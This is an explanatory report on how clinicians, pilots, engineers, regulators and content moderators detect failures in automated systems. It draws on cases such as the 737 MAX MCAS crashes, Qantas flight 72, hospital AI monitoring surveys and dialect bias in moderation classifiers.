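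None of these tools worked reliably when the cue was unknown, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Highlighting could also suggest that a model relied on a false cue when it did not. The tools are therefore better for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one. A dermatologist who knows about pen marks can ask an ML specialist to test for them, but the specialist may not know what to test for from heat maps alone.

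*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes how ML researchers and dermatologists together examined five AI systems that judge whether a skin lesion is likely to be melanoma. The ML researchers used a second model to alter photographs until a system changed its answer. Two dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences, without needing to understand how either model worked.

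The dermatologists found that the systems relied partly on signs they would use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also responded to features that should not matter, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. An ML researcher could have produced the altered images alone but might not have known which differences were medically important. The audit shows which features can affect a system's diagnosis, but not how many real patients the system will misdiagnose as a result, so it does not replace testing on patients' records.

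### How common is monitoring?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report that they check it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey from 2024. These are their results for hospitals that use such models:

| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
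|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71%, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check accuracy or bias locally.

These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is. About half of the hospitals responded, typically through the chief information officer, who may be responsible for the systems. A hospital could also answer yes after a single check. A hospital that had tested Epic's sepsis model against billing codes would count as having evaluated its accuracy, and might have found nothing wrong.

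Abdelqader and colleagues are much gloomier. They write that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but they give no figure. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a hospital can check a model occasionally without doing so systematically.

Chang and colleagues also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Hospitals most often named a dedicated AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%), and least often IT staff (41%). 74% named more than one body. The published categories don't include frontline clinicians, so the survey can't show how often their reports reach the evaluators.

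*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) suggests that this link is often missing. It describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot judge how the studies were chosen. A study, especially one written soon after launch, may also fail to mention an arrangement that exists. The finding is therefore consistent with widespread monitoring by committees, but it is weak evidence about how many hospitals leave clinicians out.

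*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) retrospectively applied a checklist to two hospital AI projects in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, but local testing, staff preparation and rules for monitoring or stopping the system were less so. It was also unclear who clinicians should turn to when they disagreed with the AI. Two projects cannot represent the whole health service, but UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), which reports a survey of more than two dozen American health-system leaders, also found significant gaps in validation and in places to test AI.

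Hospitals now have more AI to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations. The 2024 figures on monitoring cover only predictive models, which produce a score that a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient. Notes can't be checked that way, so someone has to compare them with the recording or ask the doctor who was there.

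Hospitals face growing but limited outside pressure to monitor their AI. The trade publication HIT Consultant reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI that covers monitoring and validation of safety. Certification is voluntary, so the hospitals that monitor least may be the least likely to apply.

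## What does cockpit automation show about engineers and pilots?

Engineers write the rules for most cockpit automation, and a regulator certifies the aircraft before it carries passengers. This software is not trained on data, so it cannot learn a shortcut, and aviation has little equivalent to the dataset shift that hospitals have to watch for. But pilots, like doctors, rely on a system that other people designed, see only a small share of its use, and may have seconds to decide whether it is wrong. Investigators also reconstruct air accidents in great detail, so they can often establish who knew what beforehand.

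### What Boeing's engineers assumed about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS activated again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

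The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. The left sensor failed in this way on three flights, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared in 2019:

| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the day before the crash | About 20° | Reversed several nose-down movements, then switched off the stabiliser's motor | Landed safely |
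| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Reversed more than 20 nose-down movements, but the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the motor, but apparently switched it on again later | Crashed, killing 157 people |

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, pilots tested this failure in an engineering simulator, and Boeing rated it "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

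That rating determined how much protection the system needed. As a rule of thumb, certification guidance allows at most one major failure per 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure per billion. Boeing's assumption about pilots therefore affected the aircraft's design, including whether one sensor was enough.

In the simulator test, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The crews had to work out which of several procedures to follow while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts together would affect pilots, and that none of the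 three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing's engineers had therefore consulted pilots, but had asked them about an artificially simple problem. One of the pilots had also given them a warning. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

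The regulator could not easily correct the assumption because it did not fully understand the system either. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel that reviewed the certification found that the documents submitted to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", as Reuters reported. The panel also found that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked and had only limited involvement in overseeing it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Having several engineers who each understood part of the system did not guarantee that anyone had checked the whole.

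### What airline pilots were not told

Airline pilots knew much less, because Boeing left MCAS out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. The House committee also found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

Leaving software out of an aircraft's manual can make it harder for pilots to recognise a problem, which they must do before they can use the right procedure. There is a reasonable argument for leaving some out, since pilots cannot memorise every piece of software on an aircraft and the procedure for a runaway stabiliser is the same whatever the cause. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped when they intervened,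 and started again five seconds later. A pilot who did not know the software existed could easily take this for several separate problems.

The crew that flew the aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash did work out how to control it. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. A third pilot was also travelling in the cockpit, according to Indonesia's final accident report. It is impossible to know whether two pilots would have found the answer without the third.

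The crew had successfully overridden the automation, but nobody passed on the most useful thing they had learned. After landing, the captain told a maintenance engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for another system. According to the Indonesian report, he did not mention the shaking control column or the runaway stabiliser. Maintenance staff worked on the faults he had reported, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the bad sensor still in place.

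### The risk analysis after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions on how to recognise the signs of a false sensor reading, then switch off the stabiliser's motor and leave it off. Meanwhile, Boeing worked on new software.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that continuing to fly the existing design without fixing the software could lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The House committee later published this analysis. According to the committee's chairman, the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

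A 99% success rate, though excellent for most human tasks, would still mean 15 crashes in 1,500 activations, and a large fleet flies for decades. The rate was also optimistic, because only two crews had faced the fault by then and one of them had crashed. The FAA was relying on its new instructions to make an enormous difference.

The Ethiopian crew faced the fault four months after the FAA issued those instructions. They discussed the switches and turned the motor off, as the instructions required. But this left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric movements of the stabiliser, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

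Regulators grounded the aircraft after this crash. In its summary of its review of the changes, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated nose-down commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and acts only once each time both measure too steep an angle.

### Pilots who lose track of what the automation is doing

The MAX crews did not know about MCAS, but pilots can also misunderstand automation that their manuals describe. An autopilot has many modes, each with a different target, and can switch between them without a new command. Pilots who mistake one mode for another may give the autopilot a sensible instruction that produces a dangerous result.

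In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people, probably because the autopilot was in the wrong mode. The crew appear to have intended a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at their speed would have meant losing about 800 feet a minute. The autopilot was controlling the rate of descent instead, and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "33". Airbus later changed it to show the rate in four digits.

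Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, tested for this kind of confusion in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994). Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 trip filled with situations that earlier surveys and incident reports had identified as confusing, such as having to predict what the flight management system would do next. The pilots could operate the system in ordinary situations, but unusual ones revealed gaps in their knowledge of its modes and in their awareness of which mode was active. Sarter and Woods warned that these gaps could matter in an emergency.

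The pilots tested were experienced, so a lack of flying alone can't explain the gaps. Routine flights may even hide them, because a pilot can use the same few modes for years without meeting a situation that exposes a mistaken belief about the others.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the labels that show the automation's mode. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not realise what it meant for the flight.

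Watching speed and altitude is sensible because they reveal a problem whatever its cause, though they do so only once the aircraft has begun to do the wrong thing. Engineers can reduce mode confusion by removing unnecessary modes and making changes more obvious, as Airbus did with its display. But they need to watch pilots using the modes to find out which ones confuse them.

### Missed events and false warnings

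The early experiments on automation bias also took place in simulated cockpits. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning. For example, it might not make an altitude change that air traffic control had requested. The pilots could have noticed these failures on their other displays, but they missed about 55% of them.

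The researchers also showed pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine instruments remained normal. In questionnaires, pilots had said that such a message alone would not prove there was a fire, but every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, so their accounts would have misled an investigator.

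Shutting down an engine after a fire warning can be reasonable, because an airliner can fly on one engine and ignoring a real fire could be disastrous. The false memories are stronger evidence of bias, because they suggest the pilots believed they had confirmed the warning when they had not.

That experiment had no group without automation, so it can't show how many of the failures the pilots would have missed anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, with 80 students and a simpler task of watching gauges and tracking a target. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events the aid was designed to miss. Students with the aid had the same gauges but responded to only 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time. Students have less to lose than pilots, but the professional breast-screening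 readers showed a similar pattern.

Two studies found that a second person did not reduce errors from relying on automation, although airliners have two pilots partly as a safeguard. Skitka and colleagues tested students alone and in pairs in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss an event the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong advice. Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) and again found crews no better protected than individuals. Some crews shared the false memories of an engine fire. If two people wait for the same alert, they will mostly miss the same events, so the second adds little.

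The students followed wrong advice less often after researchers taught them about automation bias, but they missed just as many events that the automation had not flagged. Among the professional crews, neither training nor on-screen reminders to check the automation had a measurable effect. Having two pilots still has advantages, since one can fly while the other runs a checklist, and either can take over if the other falls ill.

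### Faults that pilots deal with

Accidents and experiments with planted failures give a gloomy picture of pilots because they leave out the flights on which a pilot handled a fault without further incident. A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' representatives tried to correct for this in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 confidential reports, and notes by cockpit observers on more than 9,000 ordinary flights.

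The group concluded that pilots frequently deal with equipment faults, changes of plan and other unexpected events, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes lose track of modes, trust the automation too much or make mistakes when flying by hand. These findings are compatible, because a pilot may handle hundreds of small problems correctly and still fail to recognise a rare one.

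Removing pilots because they appear in so many accident reports would therefore be a mistake, unless the replacement could also handle the problems that never appear in those reports. Nobody has a complete count of these problems, because observers can record how a crew responds to a fault but cannot be sure what would have happened if the crew had done nothing.

In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Indian Ocean when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring more than 100. Less than three minutes later it dropped again. The pilots regained control both times, dealt with a stream of fault messages they could not explain, and landed at an airfield in Western Australia about 50 minutes after the first drop.

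Investigators took three years to find the cause. One of three units supplying flight data had sent out brief, false readings of the wing's angle to the air. The flight control computers normally filtered out such spikes. *Single Event Upset*, an article by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, explains that two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could get through, and that the computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. Airbus redesigned the software that processed these readings.

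According to the Australian investigators, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. If a pilot flies 20,000 hours in a career, that is one event in 1,400 careers, so ordinary experience could not have taught the crew to expect it.

Engineers helped pilots before fully understanding the failure. Within weeks, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off a data unit that behaved like the one on flight 72. In December 2008 the same kind of unit failed on another Qantas A330, whose crew followed the new procedure and returned to Perth without a sudden drop. The second flight might have been uneventful anyway, since most such failures did not produce data spikes with the timing that caused the drop on flight 72. But the procedure took the crew only seconds to follow, and they could not have worked it out themselves in the air.

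### The A320 upset in October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigation records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

The pilots handled only part of this event, and engineers weren't the only people with evidence about its cause. The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigator. The pilots' main contribution was deciding to land early so that injured people could get help. They also had a message on their screen reporting a fault in one of the computers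 that control pitch and roll.

JetBlue's technical staff then examined the flight recorder data and identified the same computer as the source. According to the airline's report to the FAA, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, staff replaced the computer, tested the system and found it fit to return to service. This was a sensible repair to one aircraft, but it would not have fixed a weakness in the software, because a new computer running the same version would have it too.

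It took the manufacturer's engineers to find that weakness. Airbus reproduced possible causes on a test simulator connected to real aircraft components and, according to SIDC, ruled out everything except corrupted data from a high-energy particle. Such a particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse. In an alert on 28 November, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus traced the vulnerability to one version of the software on one type of computer and told airlines to return to the previous version before the next flight. European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day.

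Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the action covered about 6,000 aircraft. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 American aircraft might need the work, at three hours per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for it.

Airlines had installed the faulty version in an update that, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, was intended to protect against loss of control. A pilot could not have detected the new weakness by flying the aircraft, which behaved normally unless something corrupted its data.

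The cause is still not fully settled. Airbus blamed solar radiation, but SIDC points out that no burst of solar particles was under way that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a software safety engineer suspects that the update added a function whose results the aircraft's other computers did not check, though he calls this a guess. The NTSB's investigation remains open, and its latest published account describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor.

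Airbus and the regulators could act before they had a complete explanation because they knew that earlier versions did not have the vulnerability. They also knew that in the worst case the computer could move the tail surfaces hard enough to break the aircraft, and no pilot could recover from that. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, regulators had relied mainly on better instructions to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because Airbus had an approved earlier version to return to and Boeing did not.

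Pilots may also have had earlier signs of trouble. Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, allege that the airline already knew of a recurring autopilot fault involving these computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the airline had evidence of a fleet-wide problem from individual incidents before anyone was hurt.

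### How aviation combines what pilots and engineers know

Aviation has several ways of using one crew's experience to warn others. The best-known American one was set up after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

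In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. NASA staff remove names before releasing a report, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

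Such reports can show what pilots do not understand as well as what has gone wrong. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American captain filed one that called the 737 MAX flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The captain did not know how MCAS could fail, but could tell that pilots lacked information they needed. Such a report helps only if someone with authority over the manual or the design acts on it.

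Reports depend on what people notice and choose to write down, so many airlines also collect data from routine flights. Analysts search the recordings for events such as unusually steep descents or late touchdowns, and compare them across thousands of flights. The recordings show what the aircraft and its controls did, but not what the pilots were thinking. If several crews descend too fast at one airport, analysts may need to ask them whether the cause was a confusing chart, an instruction from air traffic control or the autopilot.

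Both sources are useful for faults that leave traces before an accident. Neither would have been likely to reveal the Qantas aircraft's weakness, which had never caused a sudden drop before. For failures like that, aviation relies on investigators who can take equipment apart and require different organisations to compare what they know. In the JetBlue investigation, the NTSB brought in the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union, while Airbus, Thales and the European regulator advised the French representative. Investigators can then check an engineer's account of the software against the recorder data and a pilot's account of the flight.

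As a final step, regulators who find an unsafe condition can issue an airworthiness directive that forbids further flights until the airline has done specified work. Individual pilots then don't have to decide whether a fault seen on another aircraft makes their own unsafe. But the regulator may choose the wrong remedy, as the FAA did in its first directive on the 737 MAX.

### Why training could not make the 737 MAX safe

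Pilots caught failures they could see in the aircraft's behaviour and still had time to correct. The first Lion Air crew stopped the nose-down movements without knowing that MCAS existed, and the Qantas crew landed safely without knowing about the data spikes. Engineers and investigators found the causes, which lay in a design or software version shared by many aircraft. Neither group found problems reliably. Pilots often missed mode changes and failures that triggered no alert, and Boeing's engineers and the FAA approved a design that depended on a single sensor.

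Practising with the shaking column, the conflicting alerts and the repeated nose-down movements would probably have given the 737 MAX crews a better chance of recognising the problem. But to design that training, Boeing would first have had to identify the combination of failures that it had left out of its own simulator tests. It would then also have had good reason to change the software.

Boeing had relied on pilots to counter a mistaken activation and had used this to justify a less robust design, but the pilots did not know they had this job. Even after they received instructions, they had to do it quickly, under stress and in an aircraft that was becoming harder to control. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to make manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots against all the alerts a failure might produce, and change the design, procedures or training where those assumptions proved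 wrong. Ordinary line pilots who do not know what is about to fail are best able to expose such false assumptions.

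## What do engineers, policy experts and moderators each catch in content moderation?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules. Nothing that happens after a platform removes a post settles whether it deserved removal, whereas a doctor may eventually find out whether a patient had sepsis, and a pilot can see whether the aircraft is descending. To check the decision, someone has to judge the post again, and that person may know the rules well but the language poorly, or the reverse.

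### From a written rule to an appeal

Large platforms moderate in roughly five steps:

1. Policy staff write a rule, such as a ban on praising terrorist organisations, and guidance on its exceptions.
2. Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled as breaking the rule or not. It gives each new post a score, and thresholds determine what happens next. For example, the platform might remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a moderator.
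3. Matching software compares images with a bank of images that reviewers have already judged. It can remove a copy without anyone looking at it.
4. Moderators decide the cases that the software or other users send them.
5. A user who disagrees with a decision appeals, and the platform reviews it again.

Policy experts know what a rule should achieve, but may not know how the software applies it. ML specialists know how well the classifier's scores match its training labels, but often can't tell whether the labels are right. Moderators know what real posts look like and which rules are hard to apply, though they see few of the decisions software makes alone. Users usually know best what their posts meant and have the strongest reason to defend them.

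The threshold, the toxicity score above which a platform removes a post, determines which mistakes the platform makes. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used toxicity model on African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. On average, the model scored text in this dialect as 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English. Suppose a harmless joke scores 0.5 in standard English and 0.9 in the dialect. A threshold of 0.8 removes only the dialect version, while a threshold of 0.95 removes neither but lets more real abuse through. Engineers can calculate how many posts each threshold would remove, but policy staff should decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable for each threat caught.

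### How researchers found a bias against a dialect

The best-known evidence of this bias is several years old. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two large collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled the tweets. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, trained a classifier on each collection and compared the errors. These are the results for the smaller collection, which had about 25,000 tweets:

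| Dialect | Overall accuracy | Other tweets wrongly classed as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate overall on tweets in African American English, so a team that compared only accuracy would have missed the problem. The figures imply that the workers had labelled at least 87% of these tweets offensive. The classifier could therefore score well by calling nearly all of them offensive, even though it was wrong about almost half of the tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive.

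The true error rate may have been higher, since the workers may also have labelled some friendly tweets offensive. To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked new workers about 1,351 tweets. When workers had no information about dialect, they answered that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. Among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, the share was 33.1%. This shows that labels can depend on what the labeller knows about the speaker, but not which answers were right, and some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

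A moderator who recognised the dialect could have reversed any of these mistakes, but measuring the difference in error rates required thousands of labelled tweets and researchers who knew enough about language to compare dialects.

Later studies found related problems in newer systems. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often predicted hate speech from words for groups, such as "black", which are common in both abuse and ordinary conversation. They flagged too many posts that challenged hate speech or used reclaimed slurs, and missed hateful posts that used coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

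The bias can also affect how developers train language models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models' accuracy at matching human preferences was about 4% lower for African American Language than for mainstream white English. These studies used different tests from the 2019 study, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

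### What regional experts recognise

In 2022, BSR, a consultancy commissioned by Meta, reported on how the company had moderated content during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed many posts, including more in Arabic than in Hebrew relative to the number of users, and had left up more of the Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

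BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta had sent some posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Those reviewers' decisions became training data, so the classifiers probably learned their mistakes. A Palestinian Arabic speaker who read a sample of the posts would be more likely to notice these mistakes than an engineer who tested the classifiers against the reviewers' decisions.

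Regional knowledge could also have prevented a much simpler error. An employee of a Meta contractor was updating a list of blocked hashtags using a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa. This hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. Almost anyone familiar with Jerusalem would have questioned the entry, but nobody with that knowledge had to approve it.

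Regional experts alone could not have determined whether Meta treated the two languages equally. BSR had no estimate of how many posts in each language broke the rules, so it could not say how many Meta should have removed. Estimating that would take a random sample of posts, including unreported ones, and reviewers who understood them.

Some of the harm came from the policy itself. Meta banned praise of designated terrorist organisations and made no exception for their role in government, although one of them, Hamas, governed Gaza. A moderator who removed a post praising a Hamas official's work in local government might have applied the rule correctly. An audit of moderators' accuracy would then count the removal as correct, so someone also has to examine the rule. According to the legal website Lawfare, Meta initially agreed to implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations fully and four partly,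 declined one and was still assessing the other six.

### Community experts and students

People with local knowledge do not always flag fewer posts. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, asked two groups to label 1,851 tweets with images from a network of young people in Chicago, many of them connected with gangs. The domain experts were two African American members of the local community. The other group was two social work students, one African American and one white, who had training and had spent a week observing the users' accounts.

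The community experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, compared with 2.9% and 4.8% for the students. When the two groups disagreed about whether a tweet was aggressive, the experts were the ones who said it was about 95% of the time. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts could tell a gesture that showed loyalty to a gang from one that insulted it. The students did not treat gestures as a sign of aggression, so adding more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

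The experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of the tweets and admitted that they had sometimes selected a label by mistake. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been cautious because someone they knew could die if they missed a threat, while the students may have wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about young Black people. The experts were also less likely than the students to treat a picture of a joint as evidence that a post was about drug use.

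Asking community experts to review every post would be impractical. Patton and colleagues found that a simple model could learn from a few dozen examples to predict, better than chance, which tweets the two groups would disagree about. A platform could use such predictions to decide which posts to send to an expert, but experts would first have to label enough posts to reveal the disagreements.

### Languages that systems handle badly

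For many languages, platforms have few examples of harmful posts and few staff who can read them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems in 11 languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless posts that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the harmful post from the harmless one. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

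Sabadin and colleagues also found that a language can appear to receive the fairest treatment because a system handles it badly. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language will rarely flag a harmless post. If a platform reports only wrongful removals, this looks like a success, although users may be getting almost no protection from abuse. An ML specialist can avoid this mistake by also measuring missed abuse, but needs native speakers to find and label it.

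Even a native speaker can't judge some messages from their words alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of someone telling a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats". This may be an attempt to isolate the child if the sender is an adult stranger, or it may be about a surprise present if the sender is an older sibling. A moderator needs to know who sent the message and what came before it.

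### Moderators who write their own rules

Reddit's volunteer moderators have more control over their software than most paid moderators do. They use Automoderator, a program that removes or flags posts matching patterns they choose, such as a particular word. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others about the program. Moderators configure it to suit their community's rules, and it saves them time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), it can also spare them some distressing material, but they have to correct its mistakes.

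Suppose moderators block a slur and then find that Automoderator has removed a comment by someone complaining of being called that slur. They can restore the comment, see which rule removed it and change that rule. In a large company, the moderator might only be able to restore the comment, while a policy team controls the rule and an engineering team controls the software.

This arrangement works partly because the software is simple. A moderator can usually predict what a word filter will remove, though writing more complicated patterns takes technical skill. The filter will still miss abuse that uses none of the listed words. Fixing a rule in one community also doesn't help another community with the same problem.

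### Two removals that users appealed

On most platforms, users can't change the rules, but their appeals can show that something is wrong. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, has examined two cases in which a post's removal was part of a much larger problem.

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* concerns an Instagram post from Brazil in October 2020. The post showed eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five with visible nipples. Meta's rules allowed such images for breast cancer awareness, but a nudity classifier removed the post because the automated system failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese on the image. The user appealed to Meta, but the company learned of the error only when the Board selected the case. It restored the post in December, after the awareness campaign had ended.

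A Portuguese-speaking moderator could have recognised this mistake immediately, but none saw the post before it was removed. The Board recommended that the company regularly examine a representative sample of automated removals, which would include those that users never appeal. Engineers later made the software better at finding text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), this change sent an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers during 30 days in 2023, instead of removing them automatically. Meta doesn't say there how many the reviewers allowed.

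In the second case, people made the original mistake and software repeated it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a drawing, in the style of the national police crest, of officers beating someone. Human reviewers wrongly added the image to a bank of material connected with criminal organisations, even though Meta's process required two reviewers to agree. The matching software then removed copies across the platform, including a post that had been online for 16 months.

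Users appealed 215 of these removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. The reviewers mostly recognised that the cartoon broke no rule, but the image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. In the case that reached the Board, Meta wrongly upheld the removal on appeal, citing a different rule.

Ten appeals could have been enough to expose the problem. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, the chance of ten in a row succeeding is 0.3¹⁰, or less than one in 150,000. Meta had a system that looked for such patterns, and it had alerted engineers around the time of the removal. But the cartoon was still in the bank when the Board raised the case a month later. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it.

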